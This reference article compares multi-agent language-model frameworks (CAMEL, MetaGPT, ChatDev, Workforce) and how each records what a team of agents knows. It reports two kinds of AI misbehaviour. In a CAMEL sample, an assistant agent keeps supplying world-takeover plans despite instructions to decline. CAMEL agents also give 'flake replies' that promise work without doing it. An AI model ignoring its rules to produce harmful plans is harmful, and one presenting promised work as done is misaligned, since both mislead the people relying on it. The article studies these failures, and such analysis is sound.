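# Role-based multi-agent frameworks for language models (CAMEL, MetaGPT, AutoGen) and how they track what the team knows

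## Agents, roles and shared state: the basic ideas

A role-based multi-agent framework is software that puts several language-model agents to work on one task, gives each a role, and controls how they exchange messages and take turns. The best-known ones, all from 2023, are CAMEL, where two agents hold a dialogue; MetaGPT, where agents take the jobs of a software company; and AutoGen, where agents converse in patterns that a programmer sets up. As a team works, it confirms some ideas, drops others and finishes parts of the job. Often the only record of this progress is the messages the agents have sent, so the next agent has to work out from them what the team already knows.

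### Agents and their transcripts

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text, and by itself it keeps nothing between calls. A program turns the model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gives this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." On each pass through the loop, the program sends the model its instructions, the goal and the history so far. The model returns a request, such as a web search or a command to run. The program carries it out, adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the agent reaches the goal or hits a limit.

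The accumulated messages of a run are its transcript, which also serves as the agent's short-term memory. This memory is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can read in one call. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the text in its window less accurately as the window fills. Many programs therefore compact a long transcript by having a model write a summary, which replaces the original messages when the agent continues. Anthropic warns that this can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance becomes clear only later.

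### What a role prompt changes

A role prompt is a standing instruction that assigns an agent its role, and it can be very short. The sample code in Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) sets up a team of three agents. The researcher is told to do research but no quantitative analysis, the coder to answer quantitative questions by writing and running code, and the manager to coordinate. All three use the same model. They differ in their names, descriptions and instructions, and only the coder has a tool for running code.

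*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) defines an agent as a tuple (θ, m, m⁰, ρ), where θ is the underlying model, m is the private memory the agent carries from turn to turn, m⁰ is the initial content of that memory, and ρ is the role. A separate function, α, lists the operations each agent may invoke. Rewriting a role prompt changes ρ but need not change θ or α. If a team does better with roles, but its tester can run tests and its programmer cannot, the improvement may come entirely from the ability to run tests rather than from the role prompt.

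Commercial tools make the same division. In Claude Code, a coding tool, a main agent can delegate work to subagents. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context window, instructions and tool access, but its model setting defaults to "inherit", which means it uses the main conversation's model. A user can choose a cheaper model for a subagent, but the role does not require a different one. The built-in subagent for exploring code can read files but has no tools for writing or editing them. Withholding those tools enforces the role more firmly than a prompt instruction, which the model could disregard.

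### How agents connect

Four arrangements of agents are common. In a dialogue, two agents alternate, and each one's message is the other's next input. In a pipeline, agents act in a fixed order and pass on their output, so a tester may receive the programmer's code without the discussion behind it. In a group chat, all agents read and post to one thread. In the fourth arrangement, an orchestrator, which may be an agent or an ordinary program, divides the task among workers and collects the results. Microsoft offers ready-made versions of the last three, along with a pattern in which agents work in parallel and one in which they transfer control to each other. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds the shared message pool, introduced by MetaGPT, where agents publish messages and subscribe to those that concern their role.

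Labels like these combine who may message whom with who picks the next speaker, two choices that Akhbari keeps separate. For example, a group chat in which every agent reads every message can still have a manager who calls on each agent in turn.

The arrangement also determines how much of the run each agent sees. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses hᵢₜ for the part of the history visible to agent i at step t. This part is much the same for every agent in a plain group chat but differs a great deal when there is an orchestrator. Anthropic describes subagents that work through tens of thousands of tokens (the word pieces used to measure text length) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Whatever the summary omits stays in the subagent's context window, which no other agent reads. Errors in the summary are passed on, and *Beyond Individual Intelligence*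 (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that one invented fact or misrouted message can spread through later rounds until the original mistake is hard to trace.

### Implicit and explicit state

A team's shared knowledge state is the information its members can rely on about what the team has established, is still testing, has ruled out and has finished. This state is implicit when an agent must infer it from the transcript, and explicit when the system stores it as separate records that agents or programs can read, check and change.

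Shared state is not always explicit. A message log that every agent reads is shared, and so is a blackboard, a common workspace where any agent may write. But if message 12 in a log proposes an idea and message 57 withdraws it, the log has no separate entry for the idea, so a reader has to find both messages and see that the later one cancels the earlier. A code repository makes state partly explicit. Its files show what the team has built but seldom what it considered and rejected.

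There are good reasons to leave state implicit. Records take effort to write and keep up to date, and a wrong entry marked "established" can mislead more agents than a wrong remark in a chat. When the whole transcript fits in the context window and the model reads it well, a separate list may add nothing. Explicit records become more useful as runs grow longer, summaries replace messages, and agents begin to depend on work they did not see.

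Zhou and Chan (2026) make the most specific version of the complaint that existing frameworks neglect the state of the team's knowledge. In *ADEMA*, they propose a system that stores hypotheses and milestones as records, where a milestone is a defined intermediate result whose completion a system can record. They write that "many shared-thread and group-chat style orchestration patterns" in earlier work leave the changing state of the team's knowledge implicit. Messages accumulate, they argue, but the status of hypotheses, milestones and partly validated conclusions is "not always modeled as explicit system state".

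That remark covers many designs within a single family, and "not always" allows for exceptions even among those. Zhou and Chan give no citation or count to support it. A table in the same paper makes a broader claim. It groups CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen with a fourth framework, AgentVerse, and lists explicit tracking of knowledge among the things that remain "underexplored" in such work, which is much weaker than "absent". The abstract also claims that long tasks often fail because knowledge drifts and intermediate commitments stay implicit. This explanation could be wrong even if the description of the designs is right, since a group chat might work just as well without a list of hypotheses.

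*Aime* (2025) makes the same complaint as Zhou and Chan, naming "the absence of a shared state management system" as one thing that makes it harder for agent teams to handle complex, changing tasks. But both papers propose their own frameworks, so their agreement is not much evidence in itself, though it is a reason to examine the frameworks one by one.

### A slow website

Suppose that three agents in a group chat investigate a shop's website that has become slow. The monitoring agent reads the server's graphs, the code agent can run tests, and the database agent can inspect queries. The case and its figures are fictitious. Here is the transcript, much shortened:

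| Message | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The monitoring agent reports that pages have taken about 4 seconds since Tuesday, and proposes a memory leak in the web server as the cause. |
| 6 | The code agent reports a two-hour load test. Memory stayed flat at 1.8 GB and pages stayed slow, so a leak is not the cause. |
| 11 | The database agent reports that one query takes 3.1 seconds, and proposes a missing index as the cause. |
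| 40 | A summary replaces messages 1 to 39: slow since Tuesday; the team looked into memory use and the database; one query takes 3.1 seconds. |
| 41 | The code agent proposes checking for a memory leak and starts a two-hour load test. |

Every statement in the summary is true, but the summary leaves out how the memory check ended. "Looked into memory use" could describe either a settled question or an open one. The same agent that ran the test then repeats it, because its own report left the context window with the other messages.

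A framework that kept records beside the transcript could have held these after message 11:

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages have been slow since Tuesday | Established | Response-time graph, message 1 | Monitoring agent |
| A memory leak slows the web server | Refuted | Two-hour load test, message 6 | Code agent |
| A missing index slows the query | Being tested | Query timing, message 11 | Database agent |

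The second row now remains even if the summary drops message 6. Agents can still run another test. If a new release replaces the server's code on Thursday, the old result is no longer conclusive, and an agent can follow the link to the evidence to find out which version the test covered.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss in *CompAct-Bench*, using one agent instead of three. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had another model compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with the best one. These figures are lower than they would be in everyday use, because an agent that has to redo work fails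 under this action limit, where elsewhere it might only finish late. Among the failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when the summary had omitted something critical.

### Four questions to ask of every system

The website example turns on a few properties of the record, and one can look for them in any framework:

1. Does the system store a claim apart from the message that made it?
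2. Does the claim have a status, such as proposed, established or refuted?
3. Does the record link the claim to its evidence?
4. Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes?

These questions were written for this reference and don't come from a standard, and most frameworks were not designed to satisfy them. A system for which all four answers are "no" may still do well on a short task. Some evidence suggests that each property matters, but most of it comes from single agents.

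Results stored outside the message history remain available when the messages are removed. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, success on web-search tasks fell from 52.9% when the history was summarized a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it was summarized at three quarters. On programming tasks, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. A programming agent's edits are already saved in the files, while a searching agent's findings exist only in its history. With no history or summary, the agent completed 71.9% of the programming tasks when it started from the files as they stood at the three-quarter mark, compared with 15.6% when it started from the untouched files. However, separate storage protects only what an agent has written down. In one task, the agent had located a helper function it needed but had not yet edited anything. Four of the twelve summaries omitted the function, and the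 agent failed after all four.

A summary can keep every fact but lose a decision that followed from them, and that loss can matter. One of the search tasks asked for a person connected with an article by seven authors. Before the interruption, the agent had found a promising article, noticed that it had eight authors, and moved on. All twelve summaries included the number of authors. Three treated the article as ruled out and a fourth only listed the mismatch; the agent succeeded after each of these. The other eight left the article open as a candidate, and after five of them the agent used up all 39 remaining actions, many of them on re-checking it. This is a single task, picked as an illustration, and two of the successful runs from "ruled out" summaries still took 28 and 36 rounds.

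Links to evidence let an agent tell a finding from a guess. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the action carried out an entry in a summary, and 22 of those entries had no support in any earlier output from the environment. The agent cannot tell such an entry from an observed fact. Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*. Their agent keeps a compact list of facts, hypotheses and work items, with links to an archive of what it did and saw. If a later test fails, the program can bring back the observations behind work that the agent had marked as complete. On 150 software-repair tasks, run three times, this raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9% with almost no change in the amount of text processed. The comparison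 held the rest of the system fixed, so the gain came from the recovered evidence. Zheng and colleagues caution that the label "fact" marks what the agent currently accepts, which may not be true, and this applies to any such list.

A framework also has to determine which agents hear about a change. Researchers worked on this kind of problem long before language models. The truth maintenance systems of the late 1970s recorded the justification for each belief and, when a justification failed, withdrew support from whatever depended on it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply the idea to an agent's memory. When a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, their system marks the old address as superseded and follows dependency links to the restaurant tips and commuting assumptions that rested on it. Across 300 test questions, switching off this last step raised the number of wrong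 answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test also supplied the links in advance, so it did not show whether an agent could identify the dependencies itself. Teams add a further difficulty because the agent that corrects a claim is often not the one relying on it. If the code agent discovers that its load test ran against the wrong server, changing "refuted" back to "being tested" helps the database agent only if the framework shows that agent the changed row before its next step.

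## CAMEL: two role-playing agents and one transcript

CAMEL is the simplest of the three frameworks and keeps little besides the conversation between its two agents. Li, Hammoud and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to replace the person who normally steers a chatbot through a long task. Someone who knows nothing about trading, for example, would struggle to tell a model step by step how to build a trading program, so in CAMEL a second model gives the instructions.

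CAMEL was also meant to produce conversations in bulk. For its AI Society dataset, a model generated 50 roles for each side and 10 tasks for every pairing, which gave 25,000 conversations that researchers could study or use to train other models. Some gaps in CAMEL's records are not defects, because short conversations produced for a dataset need less record-keeping than a project that runs for days.

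### From an idea to a conversation

A person supplies a rough idea and two roles. In Li and colleagues' main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market, and the roles are a stock trader and a Python programmer. The trader is the "AI user", which gives instructions, and the programmer is the "AI assistant", which carries them out. Both agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo.

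Before the two agents start, another agent, the task specifier, turns the idea into a concrete task. It is prompted to be creative and to stay within a word limit. Here it specified a bot that would monitor social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trade on the result. The person had not asked for this, but both agents then took it as the task.

Each agent then receives a system prompt, and the two prompts are nearly symmetrical. The assistant's prompt names both roles, repeats the task, and forbids the assistant to flip roles or give instructions. The assistant must begin each reply with "Solution:" and end with "Next request." The user agent must give one instruction at a time until it judges the task complete, then reply with only an agreed end-of-task token. Li and colleagues call the method inception prompting, because people write prompts only at the start and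 the agents prompt each other after that.

In the trading example, the trader agent first asks for the necessary libraries, and the programmer agent replies with a list and the commands to install them. The trader then asks the programmer to import the libraries, set up access to Twitter, write a function that rates the sentiment of a tweet, and so on. After 14 instructions, the trader sends the end-of-task token.

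Most of the text in these prompts sets rules for the conversation, and one line assigns the role. To test the effect of the rules, the CAMEL team removed most of them but kept the roles, the task and the ban on flipping roles. The team then used GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, to compare the final solutions. It rated those from the full prompts better on 75% of the tasks and those from the stripped prompts better on 25%. Both versions had the same roles, so the difference came from the rules, and the experiment did not test whether it helps to call an agent a stock trader.

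A critic, either a person or another agent, can join the conversation and choose among several messages that the user agent or the assistant proposes at each step. In one example, a postdoc and a PhD student write a research proposal, and a professor picks the best of three openings and explains what is wrong with the other two. The current software runs the task specifier by default but not the critic, according to *Camel.societies.role playing* by CAMEL-AI, the open-source community that maintains the framework.

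### The only state that changes

Li and colleagues write Iₜ for the instruction at step t and Sₜ for the solution that answers it. The conversation so far is the set of these pairs:

Mₜ = {(I₀, S₀), …, (Iₜ, Sₜ)}

Three equations then describe one round:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(Iₜ₊₁, Sₜ₊₁)}

The user agent U reads all earlier instruction-solution pairs and writes the next instruction. The assistant A reads the same pairs plus the new instruction and writes a solution. The program adds the new pair to the set M, and the next round begins. U and A are each a model with a fixed system prompt, so only M changes during the conversation. No step removes a pair from M or marks one as superseded.

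Both agents therefore have the same history. But M has no separate entries for finished subtasks, rejected ideas or open problems, so the user agent has to infer them from the pairs each time it writes an instruction. The task counts as finished when U, given Mₜ, produces the end-of-task token instead of another instruction, and no separate test confirms that the task is complete.

The trading conversation shows how this can go wrong. The programmer agent answered the ninth instruction with a function called `execute_trade`, which takes three inputs and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. It answered the eleventh with another function of the same name, which takes seven inputs and places an order with a broker. The fourteenth solution, which puts the pieces together, calls both. In Python, a later definition replaces an earlier one with the same name, so anyone who pasted these functions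 into one file would get an error at the first call. The trader agent then declared the task complete. Neither agent had run the code, but both could have seen the two definitions in the transcript. A current model would be more likely to spot the clash, but the design still relies on the model to do so.

Two optional features come closer to a written record. One is a task planner, which splits the task into subtasks before the conversation starts and gives the list to both agents. For a program to manage legal cases, it listed five subtasks, from researching what client information the firm needs to building and testing the software. The list is only text in the prompt, and no part of the system records which subtasks are finished. With the planner, more conversations ended in the end-of-task token, but the assistant also made more empty promises, so some of those additional endings may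 not have been completed tasks.

The other is to run two conversations in sequence. A stock trader and a technical lead first agree on a plan, and the technical lead then works through it with a programmer. The second conversation starts from the plan alone, so any option the first pair considered and dropped is lost unless the plan mentions it.

The critic's decisions have a similar problem. M is defined to contain only instructions and solutions, so it doesn't include the options the critic rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

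### How conversations failed and ended

Li and colleagues found four recurring failures:

- **Role flipping.** The assistant starts giving instructions, and the user agent follows them. In a conversation about reviewing translations, the assistant asked for the next document, and the user agent answered like a chatbot offering help with grammar.
- **Repeated instructions.** The assistant sends the instruction back instead of answering it. Asked to design an exercise for actors, it announced an exercise and then copied out the request.
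- **Empty promises**, which the paper calls "flake replies". Asked to write a script, the assistant answered that it would write the script, and stopped there.
- **Endless loops.** The agents thank each other or say goodbye over and over. In one case the assistant remarked that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, and the goodbyes then resumed.

Empty promises are the most important failure for tracking progress. A promise is recorded in M as the solution to its instruction, just as real work would be, so the user agent has to read it closely to see that nothing was done. In a loop, by contrast, an agent can recognise that the work is over but still be unable to stop, because the program stops only on certain signals.

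The agents also lost track of their task when they needed something they could not access. If the user agent asks the assistant to schedule a meeting in its calendar, the assistant asks for access. The user agent replies that it is a language model and has no calendar to share, and neither agent returns to the original request. The CAMEL paper suggests giving agents real tools, which would remove this cause of forgetting but would not add a record of open requests.

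The prompts also did not reliably control behaviour. They required the assistant to decline instructions on moral or legal grounds, but in a sample conversation between a "hacker" and an "AGI" planning to take control of the world, the assistant kept supplying plans until it reached the length limit.

The program ends a conversation when any of these conditions holds:

- The user agent has given no instruction for three rounds.
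- The assistant has given an instruction, which counts as a role reversal.
- The user agent has sent the end-of-task token.
- Either agent has reached the model's token limit.
- The conversation has reached 40 messages.

CAMEL caps each conversation at 40 messages, or about 20 pairs, to limit cost, which grows with the square of the conversation's length. Without the cap, two agents that kept thanking each other could make thousands of calls and cost hundreds of dollars.

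Only one of the five conditions, the end-of-task token, depends on a judgement that the task is finished, and it usually wasn't what ended a conversation. The most common ending was a role reversal in the AI Society dataset and the token limit in the Code dataset of programming tasks, where solutions are long because they include code. Few conversations in either dataset reached 40 messages. Later documentation from CAMEL-AI still advises users to watch for infinite loops.

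### What the 2023 evaluation compared

Li and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from AI Society and 100 from Code, and compared the solution from each CAMEL conversation with a single answer from gpt-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 judged both sets, but people judged only the AI Society tasks, because code is hard to assess without running it. They gave 453 responses without knowing which system had produced which solution.

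| Tasks | Judge | CAMEL preferred | Single answer preferred | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Society | People | 76.3% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| AI Society | GPT-4 | 73.0% | 23.0% | 4.0% |
| Code | GPT-4 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0.0% |

The margins are large, but the two sides differed in more than the number of agents. GPT-4 first condensed each CAMEL conversation into one final solution, and the judges compared that solution, rather than the conversation itself, with an answer that gpt-3.5-turbo had written alone. CAMEL used GPT-4 for this step because it could read longer conversations, and the rewriting kept a solution's format from revealing its origin. But this also meant that a stronger model wrote the final text for only one side.

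GPT-4 was told to rely only on the conversation and to keep every explanation and piece of code, but it could still have organised the material better or fixed mistakes. Some of the sampled conversations had probably ended early, because role reversals and token limits often cut them short, and the results do not show how much GPT-4 improved them. GPT-4 also judged the Code tasks, and no one ran the programs, so an error like the one in the trading bot could have gone unnoticed.

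A conversation of up to 40 messages can also produce far more material than one reply, and the GPT-4 judge's prompt listed "level of details" among its criteria. Li and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may prefer longer answers even when those answers are not the best.

In a further comparison, the single model was told to think step by step before answering. GPT-4 still preferred CAMEL's solution on 68% of tasks and the single model's on 28%. This makes it less likely that CAMEL won only because the single model hadn't been prompted to reason first. But the single model still gave only one answer, and GPT-4 still wrote up only CAMEL's. A fairer test would let one agent work for as many rounds as the pair and have GPT-4 condense both results. The evaluation supports the claim that CAMEL's whole procedure, including the GPT-4 step, produced text that judges preferred to a single gpt-3.5-turbo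 answer in 2023. It does not show how much of that preference was due to having two roles.

### Workforce: a record for every task

CAMEL-AI's *We have added the Workforce module* (2024) announced a different way of organising agents, with a coordinator above a group of workers. According to CAMEL-AI's *Workforce*, a task agent splits the main task into self-contained subtasks, and the coordinator assigns each to the most suitable worker. Workers often run in parallel. When a worker finishes, the system stores the result for later subtasks to use. If a subtask fails, the system can try again, revise the plan or split the subtask further. One type of worker still uses the 2023 dialogue, which *Workforce* suggests for brainstorming and debate.

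Each task now has a record outside the conversation, which is the main change for a team's knowledge. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.tasks.task* lists the record's fields, which include the task's description, state, result, number of failures, assigned worker, subtasks and the tasks it depends on. CAMEL-AI's *Tasks* gives five possible states: open, running, done, failed and deleted. Ordinary code keeps the links between tasks up to date. For instance, if the system splits a task in two, any task that was waiting for the original now waits for both parts.

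Workforce also has a firmer basis for marking a task as done than the 2023 conversations had. At the lowest level, storing any result is enough, but Workforce can also have a model evaluate the result. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.workforce.utils* counts the quality as sufficient if the score is at least 70 and the evaluation recommends no recovery step. A failing task gets three retries by default, after which the whole team halts. The evaluation catches some results that promise work without doing it, which would have been accepted in a 2023 conversation, but it still depends on a model's judgement unless the task includes a real test.

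These states describe tasks, however, rather than claims. In the slow website example from the previous section, "test the server for a memory leak" could be a Workforce task. Once the load test had run, the task's state would be "done" and its result would be a text explaining that memory stayed flat. The state would also be "done" if the test had confirmed the leak, so another agent would have to read the result to learn that the leak theory was refuted. The record is still an improvement, because it would keep the code agent from repeating the test. But no field lists the team's hypotheses or which of them remain open.

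Workforce also has a shared memory setting, but it adds no such list. According to CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.workforce.workforce*, the setting gives the coordinator, the task agent and all single-agent workers each other's complete conversation histories and tool calls. Agents can then see work they took no part in, but they still have to extract the conclusions themselves from a much longer transcript. The setting is off by default. It also excludes role-playing workers, so a 2023-style pair of agents neither shares its discussion nor sees anyone else's.

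The same page describes snapshots, which serve as checkpoints. A snapshot holds the main task, the pending and completed tasks, their dependencies and the assigned workers. A person can pause the team, edit pending tasks and resume from a chosen point. In the 2023 version, a person could find out how far a conversation had got only by reading it.

CAMEL-AI's documentation explains how to use these features but does not measure their effect. A test of the task records would have to run the same workers on the same tasks with and without the records, because Workforce also adds a coordinator, tools, parallel work and retries, any of which could improve results.

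### Both versions and the four questions

| Question | 2023 dialogue | Workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system store a claim apart from its message? | No. M contains only instructions and solutions. | Partly. It stores task results, which may contain claims. |
| Does the claim have a status? | No. The user agent can only declare the whole task finished. | No. Tasks have a status, but the claims in their results do not. |
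| Does the record link the claim to its evidence? | No. Any evidence is somewhere in the same transcript. | Partly. A result is attached to its task and worker, but has no dedicated field for evidence. |
| Do those who rely on the claim learn when it changes? | Both agents receive every new message, but must work out what it affects. | Dependent tasks receive results. No documented step alerts them to a later correction. |

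The last row matters most when a finding turns out to be wrong, for example because a load test was run against the wrong server. In a 2023 dialogue, the other agent would get the correction in the next message and, with at most 40 messages to look through, would have a fair chance of seeing what else had to change. In Workforce, several workers may already have received the result. CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.workforce.task channel* specifies that a finished task's content no longer changes once the system archives it for other tasks to depend on. This gives dependent tasks a stable result, but it also keeps a mistaken one in place. A person who notices the error can restore an earlier snapshot and rerun the later tasks.

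## MetaGPT and ChatDev: software companies made of agents

MetaGPT and ChatDev, both from mid-2023, organise agents as a small software company that turns a short request, such as one for a snake game, into a program. Both keep more than CAMEL, which keeps only a single conversation. MetaGPT replaces most of the conversation with documents. ChatDev runs several CAMEL-style two-agent dialogues in a row and passes only the result of each phase to the next.

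### One request through five roles

A standard operating procedure is a fixed routine that specifies who does each step of a job and what that step must produce. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) build one into their agents' prompts and the order in which the agents run. They argue that free conversation distorts information as it passes from agent to agent, as in the game of telephone, and that documents with required headings distort it less.

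| Role | Works mainly from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Product Manager | The user's request | Requirements document |
| Architect | Requirements document | System design, with a file list and diagrams |
| Project Manager | System design | Task list |
| Engineer | Task list, design and requirements | Code |
| QA (quality assurance) Engineer | Code | Tests |

The roles differ in their tools as well as their prompts. For example, the Product Manager can search the web, and the Engineer can run code.

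Hong and colleagues print the documents from a demonstration in which the user asks for a Python app for drawing an image. The Product Manager first fills in the requirements document, whose headings include the original request, product goals, user stories and competing products. But the document describes a colour meter instead of a drawing app. The meter shows the red, green and blue values of the pixel under the mouse.

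The Architect's design also fits the colour meter. It uses Tkinter, Python's standard toolkit for windows and buttons, and a second library that reads pixels from the screen. It lists four files, and its diagrams show the classes and the order in which they call each other. The Architect writes under the heading "Anything UNCLEAR" that the requirement is clear.

The Project Manager then makes each code file a separate task. The paper prints only one file of the Engineer's code. It defines a button for choosing a colour, which suits a drawing program better than it suits a colour meter. The QA Engineer writes tests that check that the starting colour is black and that a new colour can replace it. As printed, these tests would crash because the line that imports the Engineer's class is inside a comment. Another comment suggests moving the class to `color_picker.py`, where the Engineer had already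 put it.

The demonstration ends with a working drawing program, so the two documents about a colour meter probably come from another run and got into the paper by mistake. But documents in a real run could also stray from the user's request. An agent fills in the section for the original request in the requirements document, and Hong and colleagues describe no step that compares this entry with what the user typed.

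### The message pool

Agents publish their documents to the shared message pool and subscribe to the kinds their roles require. The Architect, for instance, follows requirements documents and can ignore test reports. Agents therefore don't have to ask each other for documents, and their context windows hold less irrelevant text. According to Hong and colleagues, an agent acts only once it has received all its prerequisites from the pool, so the Engineer cannot start coding before there is a design.

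MetaGPT allows looser arrangements. *Agent Communication*, documentation from DeepWisdom, the company behind it, gives an example in which one agent subscribes to two kinds of message and works on either. This matters little in MetaGPT's standard software company, because each role mainly waits for the one before it.

A message has seven fields: an identifier, the text, an optional structured version of the text, a label for the type of speaker, the action that produced the message, the sender and the recipients. A program called the environment puts each message in the inbox of every matching agent, as shown in the code reproduced in the developer's walkthrough *MetaGPT day06 Environment组件源码 多智能体辩论*. It also adds the message to a running history, which a comment in the code marks as for debugging. If no agent matches, the program only logs a warning.

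In practice, agents work from their own inboxes and memories more than from a common board. According to *MetaGPT部分源码解读*, another walkthrough, a memory is a list of messages with an index that groups them by an attribute, such as the action that produced them. An agent can use the index to find every requirements document it has received, but not every open question, because messages don't have a field for that.

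### Running the code

In early versions of MetaGPT, agents reviewed code without running it and overlooked errors. Hong and colleagues therefore added executable feedback, in which the Engineer writes and runs tests for its own code. If a test fails, the Engineer checks the code against its earlier messages, the requirements and the design, then rewrites it and tries again. It stops when the test passes or after three retries.

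Test results are better evidence of progress than CAMEL's end-of-task token, since they don't depend on an agent's opinion of its own work. But the Engineer writes both the code and the tests, so a misunderstanding of the requirements can affect both. For example, a colour meter could pass all its tests even though the user had asked for a drawing program.

### ChatDev: a chain of conversations

*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into three phases: design, coding and testing. In the coding phase, the agents write the program and then fill in missing parts. In the testing phase, they review the code and then do a system test, in which the program runs and they see the errors. *Think-on-Process* (2024) describes a version with a fourth phase, for documentation.

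Each of the five subtasks is a dialogue between an instructor and an assistant, such as a reviewer and a programmer. The other roles include a chief executive, a chief technology officer and a tester. Qian and colleagues borrow CAMEL's inception prompting. A dialogue ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two successive edits leave the code unchanged.

Within a phase, the agents have the full dialogue, which Qian and colleagues call short-term memory. Between phases, the program passes on only the solutions. If Mʲ is the complete dialogue of phase j and τ is the operation that extracts its solution, the next phase starts with this long-term memory:

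M̃ⁱ = τ(M¹) ∪ τ(M²) ∪ … ∪ τ(Mⁱ)

The programmer in the coding phase receives the agreed design but not the discussion that led to it. If the designers considered a web version and dropped it because the user wanted to play offline, the programmer learns only that the game is a desktop program. Qian and colleagues designed it this way to fit the limited context windows of the time and keep agents focused on the current subtask. The formula also has no term for how a dialogue ended, so a solution both agents accepted looks the same as one they were still changing when they reached the round limit.

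ChatDev lets the assistant ask for missing details before it answers, a method the paper calls communicative dehallucination. For example, the assistant might ask for the exact name of an outside library and the class it needs. The instructor replies with a specific suggestion, and the assistant changes the code. CAMEL treated this kind of role reversal as a fault and ended the conversation, but ChatDev includes a limited version in its procedure. Without communicative dehallucination, the share of programs that ran fell from 88% to 84%, and the share with no placeholder code fell from 56% to 47%.

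Placeholders also show how a team can lose finished work. The share of programs without them rose from 41% after the first coding step to 62.5% after the completion step, which is meant to remove them, then fell to 57.5% after the review and 56% after the system test. These figures may come from separate runs, so the decline could be chance. Still, no record marks the code as complete after the completion step, so nothing would alert the reviewer if a later edit put a placeholder back.

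### Two papers, two winners

Hong and colleagues compared MetaGPT with ChatDev on seven of the 70 tasks in SoftwareDev, a set they made themselves. The seven tasks were five small games, a spreadsheet viewer and a program for managing customer records. People graded each program's executability from 1 (failure) to 4 (flawless) and counted the corrections it needed, each of up to about three lines.

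| Average per task | ChatDev | MetaGPT without executable feedback | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
| Human revisions | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |
| Tokens used | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |

Without executable feedback, MetaGPT needed almost as many corrections as ChatDev, though its programs were much longer. Most of the drop in corrections came when the Engineer could run tests. The two systems already differed in executability without this step, so that difference must have another cause, perhaps the documents.

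Seven tasks are too few to give precise averages. A second table in the same paper lists the seven individual scores, which average 3.9 for MetaGPT and 2.1 for ChatDev. MetaGPT still scores higher, but seven whole-number grades cannot average the 3.75 in the main table, so that table must use a different set of grades. On all 70 tasks, MetaGPT without feedback averaged 3.36, compared with 3.67 on the seven. There is no comparable figure for ChatDev on all 70.

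Qian and colleagues got the opposite result. They tested both systems with gpt-3.5-turbo on their own collection of software requests, and 88% of ChatDev's programs ran, compared with 41% of MetaGPT's. ChatDev also used fewer tokens, about 22,900 compared with MetaGPT's 29,300. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88% of pairs and MetaGPT's in 8%, while GPT-4 picked ChatDev's in 57% and MetaGPT's in 38%.

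The choice of model may explain part of the reversal. In a five-task trial by Hong and colleagues, MetaGPT scored 3.8 with GPT-4 and 2.8 with GPT-3.5. The two papers also used different tasks and measures, and each reported that its own system did better. Together they give no reason to think that either documents or dialogues are better in general. Neither paper analyses why whole runs failed, but other researchers later did so for both systems.

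Hong and colleagues also report that MetaGPT solved 85.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, on the first attempt, compared with a published 67% for GPT-4 alone. When they ran GPT-4 themselves and used a script to extract the code from its replies, it averaged 81.2%. Executable feedback added 4.2 points to MetaGPT's score, so without it the five roles did about as well as a single call to the same model. This is a reason to doubt the 67% baseline, but it is weak evidence about larger projects, because a single short function has little need for a requirements document.

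### What the role experiments removed

To see whether the roles mattered, Hong and colleagues ran two tasks with different teams:

| Team | Executability | Human revisions | Lines of code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | 83 | $0.915 |
| Engineer, Product Manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 | $1.059 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 | $1.204 |
| Engineer, Product Manager, Project Manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 | $1.251 |
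| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 | $1.385 |

The first and last rows differ by as much as the scale allows. Both programs failed with the Engineer alone and were flawless with four roles. The middle rows are less informative because, with only two tasks, a half-point gap in the average amounts to a one-grade difference on one program.

Each added role also added a document and at least one more call to the model. An Engineer with an Architect on the team has a file list and interface definitions that an Engineer working alone doesn't have. Across the 70 tasks, MetaGPT without feedback wrote an average of 240 lines of documents and 192 lines of code. To separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the documents, one agent in a single role would have to write the same documents in the same order and then the code. If it did as well as the team, the improvement would come from planning in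 writing, and dividing the work among job titles would be unnecessary.

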